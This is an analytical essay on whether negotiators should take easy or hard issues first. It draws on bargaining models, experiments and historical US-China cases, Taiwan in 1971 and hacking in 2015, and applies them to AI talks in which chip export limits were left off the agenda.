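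*Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that when one party delivers before the other, the first to deliver risks exploitation and has to trust its partner. Rivals usually lack that trust, so they commonly adopt a rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. The negotiators can then discuss testing before chips, because neither commitment binds until both do. When Washington decides about chips, it is choosing between a gain of 3 and a gain of 0.

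With the numbers in the table, settling the channel first does no harm. Each government gains 2 from it, and trading chips for testing is still worth 3 to each. But if easing the chip limits lowered the US payoff by 9 instead of 5, that trade would leave Washington at −1, and it would need the 2 from the channel to reach +1. If the governments had already settled the channel, they would have nothing left to offset Washington's loss.

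Washington and Beijing would also want different agendas. Washington would prefer the channel alone, which gives it 2, to the full package, which gives it 1. Beijing would get 5 from the package and only 2 from the channel, so it would have a reason to hold the channel back.

### The formal models

Economists who study agendas mostly build on a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two players take turns proposing how to divide something that both want, usually called a pie. If one rejects an offer, time passes and the pie is worth a little less to both. To study agendas, economists add a second pie and ask which one the players divide first.

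In *The importance of the agenda in bargaining*, Fershtman (1990) modeled two players who disagree about which issue matters more. He found that the order of issues can change the result, and that the result can be inefficient, meaning a different division would have been better for both. The players therefore have a reason to start by "bargaining on the agenda". According to Tiedemann (2009), in *One Thing at a Time*, when both players care about the issues equally, the order affects only how much each gets.

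Fershtman assumed that neither agreement takes effect until the players have settled both, and that chance decides who proposes on each issue. Under these rules, the player who moves first prefers to start with the issue he cares about less, and each player ends up with some of what the other wanted more. Tiedemann kept the first assumption but had the players take strict turns proposing. Each player then nearly always starts with his favourite issue instead and gets all of it.

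We can calculate how much this is worth with Tiedemann's formulas. Suppose each player puts 70% of the total value on his favourite issue, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%. If they divide one issue at a time, each receives 0.70. If they must make offers on both at once, the first to propose gets about 0.72 and the other about 0.65. A player who doesn't yet know who will go first can expect about 0.685 from joint offers, so he should prefer to take one issue at a time. The second player can safely give up the first issue because his opponent gets no value from it until they have settled the other one.

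Roman Inderst (2000) studied issues that the players can put into effect separately, so that failure on one doesn't threaten the rest. Tiedemann reports that if these players are free to make any offer, they bundle all the issues together. But Lang and Rosenthal's *Bargaining Piecemeal or All at Once?* (2001) found that in realistic settings it can make sense to make an offer on only some of the issues, and that requiring every offer to cover all of them may hurt one or both players. Tiedemann finds this surprising and attributes it to an assumption about payoffs under which a compromise between two deals can be worth less than their average.

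Most of these models assume that the players are dividing things they both want, so neither loses by agreeing. That assumption fits an incident channel, where the governments might haggle over who reports what, but not chips or testing. We therefore can't conclude from Tiedemann that Washington and Beijing could safely take up chips alone.

### What counts as a hard issue

Theorists use the word "hard" in different ways, which is partly why advice about hard issues is confusing. Flamini's *First Things First?* defines an issue as difficult if a rejected proposal might end the talks, whether or not the issue is important. In her model, the players know each other's preferences, divide the gains from one issue at a time and must wait between issues. If they value the issues similarly, both want to start with the most important one, because whatever they postpone loses value. But both want to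 postpone an issue that could end the talks.

The incident channel illustrates why. If opening with chips carries a one-in-four risk of ending all contact, leaving the channel until later lowers its expected value to each government from 2 to 1.5. Settling the channel first avoids that loss.

*Negotiations in multi-issue committees* (Winter 1997) also recommends putting the most important issues first, for efficiency and stability. Yet Flamini quotes the same paper as saying that Israelis and Palestinians are better off with Jerusalem at "the bottom of the agenda", because it is the most emotional issue and perhaps the most difficult. The two recommendations are compatible if the important issues are not also the ones that could wreck the talks. But the most important issues often could, and then the theory gives reasons both for taking them first and for taking them last.

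In *The Game of Negotiations*, Busch and Horstmann (1999) call an issue "hard" when it is likely to take a long time to settle because one side doesn't know how much the other stands to gain. In their model, a buyer wants two goods from a seller. Both know that the first good is worth 1 to the buyer, but only the buyer knows what the second is worth.

Suppose the second good is worth either 0.6 or 1.2 to the buyer, the seller is 90% sure it is worth 1.2, and each round of delay again reduces a deal's value by 10%. By Busch and Horstmann's formulas, a buyer who values the second good at 1.2 offers about 1.04 for both goods at once. A buyer who values it at 0.6 instead offers 0.64 for the first good alone, although 0.47 would have been enough if that good had been the only one for sale. This offer convinces the seller that he values the second good at only 0.6, so the seller asks 0.32 for it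 instead of 0.63. The buyer who values it at 1.2 gains nothing by imitating him, because he would have to overpay for the first good and then wait for the second, which he wants more.

In this model, starting with the easy issue and being generous on it signals strength. Busch and Horstmann's result contradicts both the practitioners who warn that early concessions look weak and those who advise opening with hard issues to look tough. It also gives a precise sense in which easy agreements build momentum, since the first deal reveals what made the second one hard.

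The result depends on when agreements take effect. If they take effect only when the players have settled every issue, it no longer matters which issue is easy, and any issue that goes first has to be large. This is because a buyer who gave way on a small issue could win it all back on the large one, so his concession would prove nothing. When the buyer signals in this way, he is equally happy for agreements to take effect at once or only at the end, but the seller prefers each agreement to take effect at once.

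Bac and Raff argued in 1996 that proposing an agenda can reveal a bargainer's strength. Busch and Horstmann object that the bargainers in that model take issues one at a time only to avoid losses from waiting, and that they could have revealed their strength just as well with a single offer covering all the issues. In a companion article, *Signaling via an agenda in multi-issue bargaining with incomplete information* (1999), Busch and Horstmann show that the choice of agenda can also reveal how patient a bargainer is.

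Beijing knows better than Washington how badly China needs American chips. If Washington overestimates the need, Beijing might gain by being generous first on an issue whose value both sides know and leaving chips for later. This could explain what China did in September, but not very convincingly. In the model, the first concession has to give up more than a desperate buyer would be willing to, and China gave up almost nothing with the incident channel.

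### Starting small

So far both governments have kept whatever they agreed. If one of them might not, an easy first agreement can serve as a test.

Suppose a government gains 3 if its partner keeps a deal and loses 7 if the partner breaks it. If *p* is the probability that the partner is trustworthy, the deal's expected value is 3*p* − 7(1 − *p*), which is 0 at *p* = 0.7. A government that puts *p* at 0.6 expects to lose 1 and should refuse.

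Now suppose the two sides first try a small deal, where a breach would do little harm. Trustworthy partners always keep it, and untrustworthy ones keep it half the time. Out of 100 possible partners, all 60 trustworthy ones keep the deal, as do 20 of the 40 untrustworthy ones. So a partner who keeps the deal is trustworthy in 60 cases out of 80, which raises trust to 0.75. The large deal is now worth 0.5, and the government can go ahead. In the other 20 cases, the government learns at little loss that its partner cheats. The test is worthwhile as long as the loss from a breach of the small deal is less than 2.

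But if everybody keeps the easy deal, the government learns nothing and its trust stays at 0.6. At least 15 of the 40 untrustworthy partners have to break the deal before the government can trust the remaining partners enough for the large one. So a good first agreement would tempt a dishonest partner to break it, and the other side would notice if they did.

In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), the economist Joel Watson worked out a fuller version in which the partners choose the stakes together and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the best outcomes, they generally start small and raise the stakes, and the honest and dishonest partners soon reveal themselves. They reveal themselves less quickly in his 1999 paper, where partners can renegotiate as they go.

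Watson also found that honest partners can end up cooperating however little they trust each other at first. In the simple example, three small deals in a row raise trust from 0.3 to 0.46, then 0.63, then 0.77. Building trust would take longer if the partner could be a patient cheat, who might keep every small promise to reach the large one.

The first agreement can cover a different subject from the later ones. In a research grant summary, Watson suggests that a country could show that it is willing to keep a treaty by making concessions on an unrelated issue.

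By this standard, the incident channel in its present form is a weak test. Both governments benefit from an open line, so even an untrustworthy government would keep it open. A duty to report embarrassing incidents, such as the one Yuyuan Tantian described, would be a stronger test, but each government would need a way to detect incidents the other had failed to report.

### When each agenda makes sense

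| Agenda | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Easy issue first | The sides don't need the easy issue to balance a later package, and they can put it into effect at once. The case is stronger if a failure on the hard issue could end the talks, or if the easy agreement would show whether a partner keeps its word. |
| Hard issue first | The issue is the most valuable one to both sides, and both could gain by settling it alone. Delay is expensive, and a rejected proposal would not end the talks. |
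| Package | Each side's largest gain is a loss for the other, but both gain overall. They can make all the commitments take effect together, and the extra complexity costs less than the trade is worth. |
| Leave the issue out | One side would lose more on it than the other could repay with everything else on the list. |

Chips are extremely important, but they don't meet the conditions for going first, because Washington would lose by easing the limits in a standalone deal and a rejection might end the talks. With the payoffs in the first table, the governments do best by settling the channel at once and then negotiating chips and testing as a package. This gives each a payoff of 5 without putting the channel at risk. The September agenda was therefore a reasonable first step in theory, but if chips stay out for good, the governments should not expect to agree on anything that requires a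 major concession from either. Experiments can test whether real negotiators behave like the players in these models.

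## What do experiments and statistics show about easy-first and hard-first agendas?

Researchers have often compared negotiators who settle several issues together with those who settle them one at a time, but they have less often compared starting with an easy issue to starting with a hard one. The first comparison still matters for the AI talks, because governments that settle an easy issue first have begun to settle the issues separately.

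### Packages in the laboratory

In these experiments people usually negotiate for points, and the issues are worth different amounts to each of them. Suppose Ann and Ben must settle two issues. On the first, the five possible outcomes give Ann 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 points and give Ben 20, 15, 10, 5 or 0. On the second, their scores are swapped. If they meet in the middle on both issues, each gets 30 points. If Ann gets her best outcome on the first issue and Ben gets his on the second, each gets 40.

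Meeting in the middle is called compromise, and the trade is called logrolling. Froman and Cohen (1970) compared the efficiency of the two in *Research reports. Compromise and logroll*. Ann and Ben could also make the trade one issue at a time, but whoever gave way first would have to trust the other to give way in turn.

The early group experiments gave mixed results. Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman (1988), in *Group negotiation*, expected small groups that followed an explicit agenda to earn less in total than groups without one, but found no support for this. When a majority could impose a deal, however, groups with an agenda divided the points more unequally, and their members were more likely to form a coalition against the others.

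*Negotiation in small groups* (Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman, 1989), published a year later by the same researchers, compared sequential agendas with packages. Groups of three negotiated three issues, each with five possible levels. Groups that took the issues in sequence were less likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements. The two studies' results may differ because a group without an agenda can still drift from one issue to the next, while a group with a package agenda has to consider them together.

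Under majority rule, the sequential groups reached significantly less beneficial agreements than groups in any other condition. This makes sense because two members who can outvote the third on each issue have no need to offer that person anything on another issue. But the United States and China each have a veto, so their talks are more like those of the groups that needed unanimity. The 1989 result therefore probably overstates what the two governments would lose by taking issues one at a time.

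*The Impact of Consideration of Issues and Motivational Orientation On Group Negotiation* (Weingart and Brett, 1993) provides better evidence from two studies of four-person groups. In the first, with a sample of 84, groups that considered the issues simultaneously were more likely to agree and reached better agreements. In the second, which looked at what the negotiators said to each other, groups that considered the issues simultaneously exchanged more information, and their members better understood each other's priorities.

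Groups that discussed the issues one by one overcame the handicap when their members were oriented towards cooperation, because they reciprocated each other's concessions. Rival governments can't count on such reciprocity. They could still learn about each other's priorities by discussing all the issues before settling any, though for Washington even discussing chips might look like a concession.

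In a newer experiment, *Negotiating when outnumbered*, Patton and Balakrishnan (2012) had a single salesperson bargain face to face with a team of buyers. Negotiating the issues together produced more agreements that traded one issue against another, more profit for the seller and more satisfied buyers. The experiment is useful here because the bargaining had two sides, though one was a team. It also suggests that packages can help even when negotiators aren't in a group whose members can gang up on each other.

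### Which issue goes first

*Toward a Theory of Agenda Setting in Negotiations* (Balakrishnan, Patton and Lewis, 1993) reported that most research on two-party talks up to then dealt either with a single issue or with several issues bargained at once. It offered propositions about when taking issues one at a time would work better or worse, and left the testing to later work. The 2012 sales experiment, which addressed part of that question, found that when the salesperson and the buyers took issues one at a time, the order affected the seller's attitude before the talks, the seller's bargaining style and the likelihood of an agreement. The best order for a sale may not be the best for talks between governments, but the result suggests that order can affect whether the two sides reach a deal.

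The order of issues can also affect whether talks happen. *Negotiating Power* (Kteily, Saguy and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments in which people received an invitation to negotiate from another group. Some invitations put the consequential issues first and others left them until later. As noted earlier, these experiments found that weaker parties want the consequential issues first and stronger parties want them later.

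In one experiment, Palestinians in the West Bank and Jewish Israelis each considered a hypothetical agenda from the other side. Both groups agreed that Israel was more powerful. Palestinians were more willing to negotiate if the Israelis proposed starting with the hardest issues, while Israelis were more willing if the Palestinians proposed starting with less contentious ones. The Harvard Program on Negotiation concludes that a weaker party should propose starting small to get the stronger one to the table, then bring in the larger issues so that the sides can trade.

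On chips, China is in the weaker position because it wants to change a status quo that the United States controls. The experiments would predict that Beijing wants chips discussed early and Washington wants them discussed late or never. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation behaved as predicted. In 2026, Beijing accepted talks without chips, which is closer to the Harvard advice, but it has yet to get chips onto the agenda. The experiments don't show whether it will, because they measured people's willingness to start talks, not the outcome.

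### Farm trade, 1970 to 1999

The largest body of field evidence on packages comes from agriculture, which rich countries have been especially reluctant to open to imports. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001) covers 156 negotiations between the United States and Japan and 114 between the United States and the European Union, each about one product or group of products. Davis rated each outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation.

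Davis also scored how firmly each negotiation tied farm products to industry or services. Talks about farming alone scored 0, and loose combinations, in which each issue could proceed at its own pace, scored 1. The Tokyo Round of world trade talks in the 1970s scored 2. The Uruguay Round of 1986–1994, whose parts had to be agreed together, scored 3, as did legal complaints that covered both farm and industrial goods.

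The table gives the estimated change in the chance of major liberalisation, in percentage points, with the other factors held at their averages.

| Change in the negotiation | Japan | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| From no linkage to the strongest linkage | +70 | +41 |
| A ruling that the policy broke trade rules | +66 | No significant effect |
| A formal complaint settled in consultations | No significant effect | +24 |
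| From no US threat to the strongest threat | +38 | No significant effect |

Linkage is the only factor in the table with a clear effect on both. The published article, *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004), uses case studies to explain why. A package gives exporters a reason to lobby for concessions on farming, since they gain nothing until the farm talks succeed. In 1991 the head of the world trade body proposed a draft under which governments would conclude all parts of the Uruguay Round together. Japan's export association immediately endorsed the whole draft and urged its government to be more flexible on agriculture. Two years later Japan ended its ban on rice imports. But in a 1998 regional negotiation where participation was voluntary and flexible, Japan refused even a small concession on fish.

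In the Tokyo Round of trade talks, success on easier issues did not spread to farming, which was harder. *Agricultural Trade*, Schoppa's review of a book by Davis, recalls that negotiators treated farming as a side issue. They made great progress on tariffs for manufactured goods, while Europe refused to modify its farm policy and Japan kept many of its quotas. Europe agreed to negotiate over farming in the next round only on the promise that services would be included.

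These estimates are less reliable than estimates from 270 independent cases would be. About 47 of the cases come from the Uruguay Round, and all of those have the highest linkage score. If that round succeeded for some other reason, the estimates could overstate the effect of linkage. Davis controlled for budgets, economic growth and domestic politics, but statistical controls can't make cases from the same round independent.

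### Alliance talks, 1815 to 1945

Unlike farm negotiators, great powers negotiating alliances had no international trade body to hold a package deal together. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) studied whether offering trade cooperation helped them agree. Earlier collections of alliance data covered only treaties that states had signed, so Poast searched diplomatic histories for talks that failed. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast 2013) counts 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 involving at least one European power, of which 127 ended without agreement.

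Poast matched talks that included a trade offer with similar talks that did not. From 1860 to 1945, an offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have failed to record some offers in talks that collapsed, which would make these offers look more effective than they were. Allowing for this, Poast put the largest possible effect at 23 points.

From 1815 to 1859, trade offers instead lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. Poast explains that most governments began to value open trade only after Britain and France signed a major trade treaty in 1860. In 1816, for instance, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain asked Spain to open the colonies to trade, and Spain refused. The issue Britain added made the deal worse for Spain, as the sovereignty demand did in the bargaining example.

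All of this rests on very few offers. Poast found only 12 trade offers and eight aid offers in the whole period. Such offers may be rare because linkage is hard to arrange or unpopular at home.

Linkage may also help agreements last. Poast looked at buffer states, which lie between two hostile rivals and are especially likely to be invaded. Those whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded less often than other buffer states, and their allies less often broke the terms opportunistically. An ally that profits from the trade has more to lose by abandoning its partner.

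### The selection problem

Mediators use both orders. In 2003, Joshua Weiss described their sequencing strategies, including gradualism, which starts with easier issues, and tackling the largest obstacle first. Comparing how often each succeeds wouldn't reliably show which works better, because mediators don't choose at random and are likely to postpone an issue because it is hard.

Suppose there are 100 disputes. In 50 of them the main issue is moderate, and the sides settle it 80% of the time. In the other 50 it is severe, and they settle it 20% of the time. Assume that postponing the issue does not change the settlement rate in either group. Negotiators postpone 10 of the moderate issues and 40 of the severe ones.

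They eventually settle 16 of the 50 postponed issues (8 moderate and 8 severe), or 32%, and 34 of the 50 they take up at once (32 moderate and 2 severe), or 68%. Postponement had no effect, but it appears to have cut the success rate by more than half.

An experimenter avoids this by assigning the agenda. A historian has to compare disputes that were equally hard to begin with, as Poast tries to do by matching on things like the size of the armies, whether the states shared borders and whether a crisis was under way. But the diplomats knew more than that about their chances, and may have made or withheld offers accordingly.

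The bias can also make packages look more effective than they are. Poast notes an argument that states add issues to a treaty only when they are already likely to agree on the main one. In that case, linked treaties would do well even if linking the issues had no effect.

*Causal Inference without Ignorability* (Mebane and Poast 2013) deals with cases where an analyst doesn't know why, or even whether, a negotiator used a tactic. Its method gives a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate. The range is often too wide to be useful unless the analyst adds an assumption, such as that the tactic never does harm. That is a strong assumption for linkage, given the results before 1860.

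The same problem will affect any verdict on the AI talks. American officials kept chips off the agenda because the issue was so divisive. If the talks later stall, that alone won't show that leaving chips out was a mistake, since they might have stalled sooner with chips included. A string of small agreements wouldn't show that the decision was right, either.

### From points and farm quotas to nuclear powers

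The laboratory results about information carry over best. Groups that negotiated one issue at a time learned less about each other's priorities, and officials who discuss only incident reports similarly learn little about how much the other side values a testing rule or a chip licence. It is harder to say how much the governments would gain from a package. Ann and Ben can split each issue and still get 30 points each, but in the bargaining example Washington and Beijing would veto both chips and testing if they took them separately. A package could therefore be worth more to the two governments than to people in an experiment, provided both kept their promises, since governments have no experimenter to pay out what they agree on.

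Formal trade disputes sometimes helped secure concessions in the farm talks. Japan expanded its beef quota in three separate negotiations and ended it only in 1988, after the United States began a formal dispute. Many politicians in Japan's governing party had wanted to wait for a ruling so that the concession would be easier to defend. But Europe kept its ban on hormone-treated American beef despite sanctions and two rulings against it. A nuclear power with a security interest to protect would probably behave more like Europe, so a US-China package would have to rely on both sides continuing to benefit from it.

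Alliance negotiators are the closest match in that they also had no court above them and their states' survival could depend on the result. But allies want each other to be strong against a common enemy, while Washington restricts chips to keep a rival weaker. A trade concession that makes an ally richer can serve both partners, but a chip concession that makes China stronger may harm the United States.

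The alternatives to a deal matter too. In the 1989 experiment, people with a better fallback earned more for themselves. In *Arguing about Alliances*, Poast finds that alliance talks failed when the parties' war plans were badly incompatible or when one party had an attractive alternative to agreement. On chips, Washington's alternative is to keep its current controls, and Beijing's is to build its own industry. The better each government thinks its alternative is, the more the other would have to offer for a package to succeed, whichever issue they discuss first.

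## How did the United States and China handle Taiwan in 1971 and hacking in 2015?

Taiwan in 1971 and hacking in 2015 divided the United States and China at the start of talks, as chips do now. Both times the two governments reached an agreement without resolving the dispute. They put Taiwan on the agenda and then published their disagreement about it. In 2015 they narrowed the hacking issue to a part that both could accept.

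### Sixteen years in Geneva and Warsaw

When the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek's government moved to Taiwan. The United States continued to recognise it as the government of all China, signed a defence treaty with it in 1954 and stationed troops on the island. The United States had no embassy in Beijing, so from August 1955 American and Communist Chinese ambassadors met in Geneva, and later in Warsaw.

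American and Chinese ambassadors met 136 times up to February 1970. Almost their only agreement, reached in the first few weeks, was that each country would let the other's civilians go home. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, later explained the deadlock to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Zhou said the American ambassador always wanted to settle small questions one at a time, so that the two sides would gradually come closer. China replied that they had to settle the fundamental questions first.

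Both positions varied somewhat more than Zhou remembered. In 1956 Beijing offered to admit American journalists, a small matter, but the State Department would not let them go. Washington also had a fundamental demand, that China renounce the use of force in the Taiwan area. But by about 1960 China was refusing to settle lesser matters until Taiwan was settled, and the talks made little progress for a decade.

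The American approach resembled Roger Fisher's advice to break a large dispute into small questions. It failed because Beijing did not see the small questions as separate. Trade and visits would have made relations look normal while American troops were still on Taiwan, and China would have given up some of its leverage for things it didn't much want.

### From a meeting about Taiwan to a meeting about anything

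In early 1970 the ambassadors agreed that a more senior official might travel to Beijing, but not on what the official would discuss. Rodman compiled the exchanges for Kissinger in *Who Invited Whom?* (1971), and *Recent Messages Between US and PRC* (1971), a declassified White House file, contains several of the texts. The table shows how the proposed subject changed.

| Date | From | What the meeting would be about |
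|---|---|---|
| 20 January 1970 | United States | Direct discussions, with no single subject named |
| 20 February 1970 | China | Questions of fundamental principle between the two countries |
| 9 December 1970 | China | The American withdrawal from Taiwan |
| 16 December 1970 | United States | Taiwan, and anything else that would improve relations or reduce tensions |
| 11 January 1971 | China | Taiwan, on which the envoy should bring a proposal |
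| 21 April 1971 | China | A "crucial question" that only senior leaders could solve |
| 10 May 1971 | United States | Whatever each side considered its main concern |
| 29 May 1971 | China | The same, with Taiwan as the first question to settle |

The messages from December 1970 onwards went through Pakistan and Romania. In the January message, Zhou said there was "only one outstanding issue" between the countries. Kissinger passed this on to Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1971), noting that the message contained no invective and implied that the war in Vietnam was no obstacle. He wondered whether Beijing would accept a solution for Taiwan carried out over a long time. Nixon wrote at the bottom of the memorandum that the Americans might be appearing too eager and should wait.

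The Americans had already started to concede some ground on Taiwan while widening the agenda. On 16 December Kissinger told the Pakistani ambassador that talks in Beijing would not be confined to Taiwan, and that it would not be difficult to withdraw American forces from the island, apart from advisers and training missions.

Sources differ on how firmly Zhou still insisted on Taiwan in April. The text of his message in the State Department's documentary series, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, refers to "this crucial question" without saying what it is. But China Daily's *Memoirs shed light on Nixon's Beijing visit*, which draws on Nixon's account, reports that the message called Taiwan the "principal and prerequisite problem". Either way, Zhou now said Nixon himself would be welcome.

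Nixon accepted on 10 May and proposed that at the meeting "each side would be free to raise the issue of principal concern to it". This sentence replaced the list the two governments had failed to agree on for years. China could say the meeting was about Taiwan and Nixon could say it was about Vietnam or the Soviet Union, without either having to accept the other's description.

In his reply of 29 May, Zhou repeated the formula almost word for word, then added that the first question to settle was, of course, the withdrawal of American forces from Taiwan and the strait. The Americans answered on 4 June only that Kissinger could discuss all issues of concern to both countries, neither accepting nor disputing Zhou's point.

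American officials had meanwhile reached a similar view of the old approach. A policy study of 27 May, printed in the same collection as Kissinger's memorandum, admitted that Washington had tried for over a decade to get Beijing to defer the central problem. It warned officials not to suggest, even by nuance, that they wanted to "put the Taiwan issue aside". It recommended making clear in private that the United States was willing to discuss Taiwan, while trying to keep the subject from crowding out everything else. The study still assumed that Washington would continue to recognise and support the government in Taipei while discussing Taiwan with Beijing.

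### Dividing Taiwan into two questions

Kissinger flew to Beijing in secret and met Zhou on 9 July 1971. He proposed seven subjects: Taiwan, Indochina, relations with other major powers, South Asia, a secure channel between the two leaders, arms control, and anything else China wished to raise. He said he put Taiwan first because he knew it was Zhou's main concern. As Zhou had in earlier messages, he described the Taiwan issue as the withdrawal of American forces.

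This wording helped Washington, but Zhou quickly went beyond it. He said that the United States must also recognise the People's Republic as China's only legitimate government and Taiwan as a Chinese province, and that the 1954 defence treaty was illegal. Kissinger said this was more than the messages had asked for, and suggested dividing the matter into a military question and a political one. Zhou objected that all of it was China's internal affair, but the conversation still followed Kissinger's division.

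Kissinger offered to withdraw two-thirds of the American forces on Taiwan, which were there for operations elsewhere in Asia, within a short, specified time after the war in Indochina ended. The rest would shrink as relations improved. He said the link to the war was not a condition, but it gave Beijing a reason to want the war over.

Kissinger offered assurances on the political question and asked for time. He said the United States would not advocate "two Chinas" or support a movement for Taiwanese independence, but could not formally recognise Beijing in the next year and a half. He also asked whether the two countries had to establish diplomatic relations before Nixon could visit. "This is not absolute," Zhou answered. He said China could understand if the Americans needed time, as long as the two sides established the general direction.

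Taiwan therefore headed the agenda, but Kissinger and Zhou put off the hardest part of it. In Warsaw the Americans had tried to separate small questions from Taiwan. Kissinger instead divided the Taiwan question itself, and offered troop withdrawals and private promises in return for delaying the political part. He told Zhou that they could certainly settle that part early in Nixon's second term. Nixon resigned in August 1974 with the question still open, and the United States did not recognize the People's Republic until 1979.

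### A communiqué that disagrees with itself

Kissinger went back in October 1971 to prepare the visit and a joint statement. According to the National Security Archive, he and Zhou met for twenty-five hours. They left easier matters, such as trade and scientific exchanges, to their assistants, whereas negotiators usually move the contested issue to a separate track. Even in the assistants' talks, the Chinese said they had no interest whatever in trade.

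Kissinger had brought a conventional draft that emphasised common ground and described disputes vaguely. By Kissinger's later account, Zhou rejected it after consulting Mao. Zhou said it was the sort of document the Soviet Union would sign without intending to keep, and proposed that each government state its own views. He had suggested something similar on a smaller scale in July when, according to the U.S. State Department's record of the second day's talks, he proposed taping a concise summary of each side's opinions at the end.

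Kissinger soon defended the idea to Nixon in a report printed in *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XVII*. He described seven drafts and eleven hours of meetings on the text. He argued that a clear statement of differences would reassure both countries' friends, whereas compromise language would leave each of them worrying about what it really meant. This mattered to Washington, which had allies in Taipei, Tokyo and Seoul, and to Beijing, which was supporting North Vietnam. Only the American wording on Taiwan was left unsettled until Nixon's visit in February 1972.

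The two governments issued the Shanghai Communiqué at the end of the visit. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library holds its text and a transcript of Kissinger's press conference. In the communiqué, China called Taiwan the crucial question obstructing normal relations and said its liberation was an internal affair in which no other country had the right to interfere. The United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait maintained that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. It said it did not challenge this position but did not say it agreed. It also reaffirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement by the Chinese themselves.

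The communiqué recorded a disagreement, but in its own paragraph the United States also moved towards China's position. It named the withdrawal of all US forces from Taiwan as its ultimate objective and said it would reduce them in the meantime as tension in the area fell. The paragraph did not mention the defence treaty. When reporters in Shanghai asked about this, Kissinger told them that the treaty still stood. Similarly, the exclusion of chips from the AI talks rests on what Greer told reporters in 2026.

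### How much of this was the Soviet Union's doing?

In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, and Beijing had to consider a larger war. Nixon wanted leverage over Moscow and help in leaving Vietnam. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs likewise says that Mao and Zhou opened relations with the United States because of the need to adjust the three-way relationship among China, the United States and the Soviet Union.

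The American study of May 1971 reached the same conclusion. According to the study, Beijing already had problems with the Soviets and wanted better relations with the United States to use against them, so it could not give Taiwan absolute priority. Without pressure from the Soviets, China would probably have rejected Nixon's formula as another attempt to change the subject. For most of the ambassadorial talks, neither government had needed the other enough to tolerate an unresolved dispute.

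But the Soviet threat did not produce an agenda by itself. Almost two years after the border fighting, China was still saying that Taiwan was the only outstanding issue, and Washington was still trying to add others. The formula of May 1971 got them past this disagreement by allowing a US president to go to Beijing before either government had changed its official position on Taiwan.

Kissinger's private promises on troops and independence contributed to the opening, along with the cleverly worded formula. The promises gave Zhou reason to believe that the issue was moving his way, and he might have been less patient if Kissinger had only agreed to disagree. The historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker treats the popular story of the opening as a partial myth that hides wrongdoing and makes later American relations with Taiwan harder to understand.

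Nobody can say exactly how much each of these contributed, because they all arrived together. But the communiqué shows that they played different roles. Its clause opposing any country's "hegemony" in the Asia-Pacific region reflected the shared worry about Moscow. The separate statements allowed that clause to appear in a document that also dealt with Taiwan.

### The cost of leaving Taiwan open

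The two governments established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. Washington recognised Beijing, ended the defence treaty with a year's notice and withdrew its remaining troops, so China got most of what Zhou had asked for in 1971. The remaining problem was arms sales. The United States agreed to make no new sales to Taiwan during 1979 but intended to resume them afterwards. Deng Xiaoping, by then China's leader, objected strongly but agreed to establish relations on the understanding that the two governments would return to the matter.

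Congress soon made that harder. In March 1979 it passed the Taiwan Relations Act, under which the United States will provide Taiwan with the arms it needs to defend itself. Beijing had deferred the issue in a negotiation with the president, and Congress changed the law before the talks resumed.

The two sides returned to US arms sales to Taiwan in a third communiqué, issued on 17 August 1982. The United States said that its sales would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually, but the text sets no end date. The same day, President Reagan signed an internal memorandum that made any reduction depend on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. His administration had also assured Taipei that it had not agreed to a date for ending the sales. China understood the communiqué as a promise to phase out the sales, while Washington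 considered any reduction conditional.

In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. The sale is hard to reconcile with any ordinary reading of the 1982 limits on such arms sales. Bush had domestic reasons to approve it, since the American election was close and jobs at the Texas plant that built the aircraft were at stake. But the United States also no longer needed China's help against Moscow, so it had less to lose from a quarrel with Beijing.

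The dispute has since interrupted talks on other subjects. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei in August 2022, China cancelled or suspended talks on climate, drugs, illegal migration and military communication. Several of these subjects were back on the list that Jake Sullivan agreed in Beijing two years later. In July 2024 China suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation, which had begun only the previous November, because of continued arms sales to Taiwan.

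These drawbacks are real, but the alternative in 1971 was probably more years of deadlock, since neither government was ready to settle Taiwan's status. The separate statements of 1972 have lasted fairly well. The shared text on arms sales that the two sides wrote in 1982 did clearer damage, because each understood it differently. Kissinger had described this danger when he explained the October draft to Nixon.

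### The cyber talks collapse

Hacking reached the US-China agenda as one broad subject. In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant traced years of hacking and theft from companies to a unit of the Chinese army. Beijing angrily denied it. In April the two governments agreed to form a working group on cyber issues, and it first met in July.

The United States and China defined the hacking problem differently. Washington accepted that states spied on each other, but complained that China stole trade secrets and gave them to Chinese companies. Beijing denied this and did not accept that spying for a government was more legitimate than spying for companies. In mid-2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance, which let China answer each US complaint with one of its own.

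On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking American firms, its first charges against a foreign state's personnel for commercial hacking. China suspended the working group the same day. Although hacking was on the group's agenda, both governments had still acted on it elsewhere, and the first major action ended the talks.

In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions on people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks. By late summer newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use them on Chinese companies. A week before Xi Jinping's state visit, Obama said the hacking would put significant strains on the relationship if the two sides did not resolve the issue. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to work out a deal before the visit.

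On 25 September 2015 the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. They also set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, with a hotline for problems that officials could not resolve. The pledge did not cover political or military spying, so it would not have prohibited a theft like the one Washington had disclosed that summer, in which hackers took personnel records on more than 21 million people. American officials attributed that theft to China.

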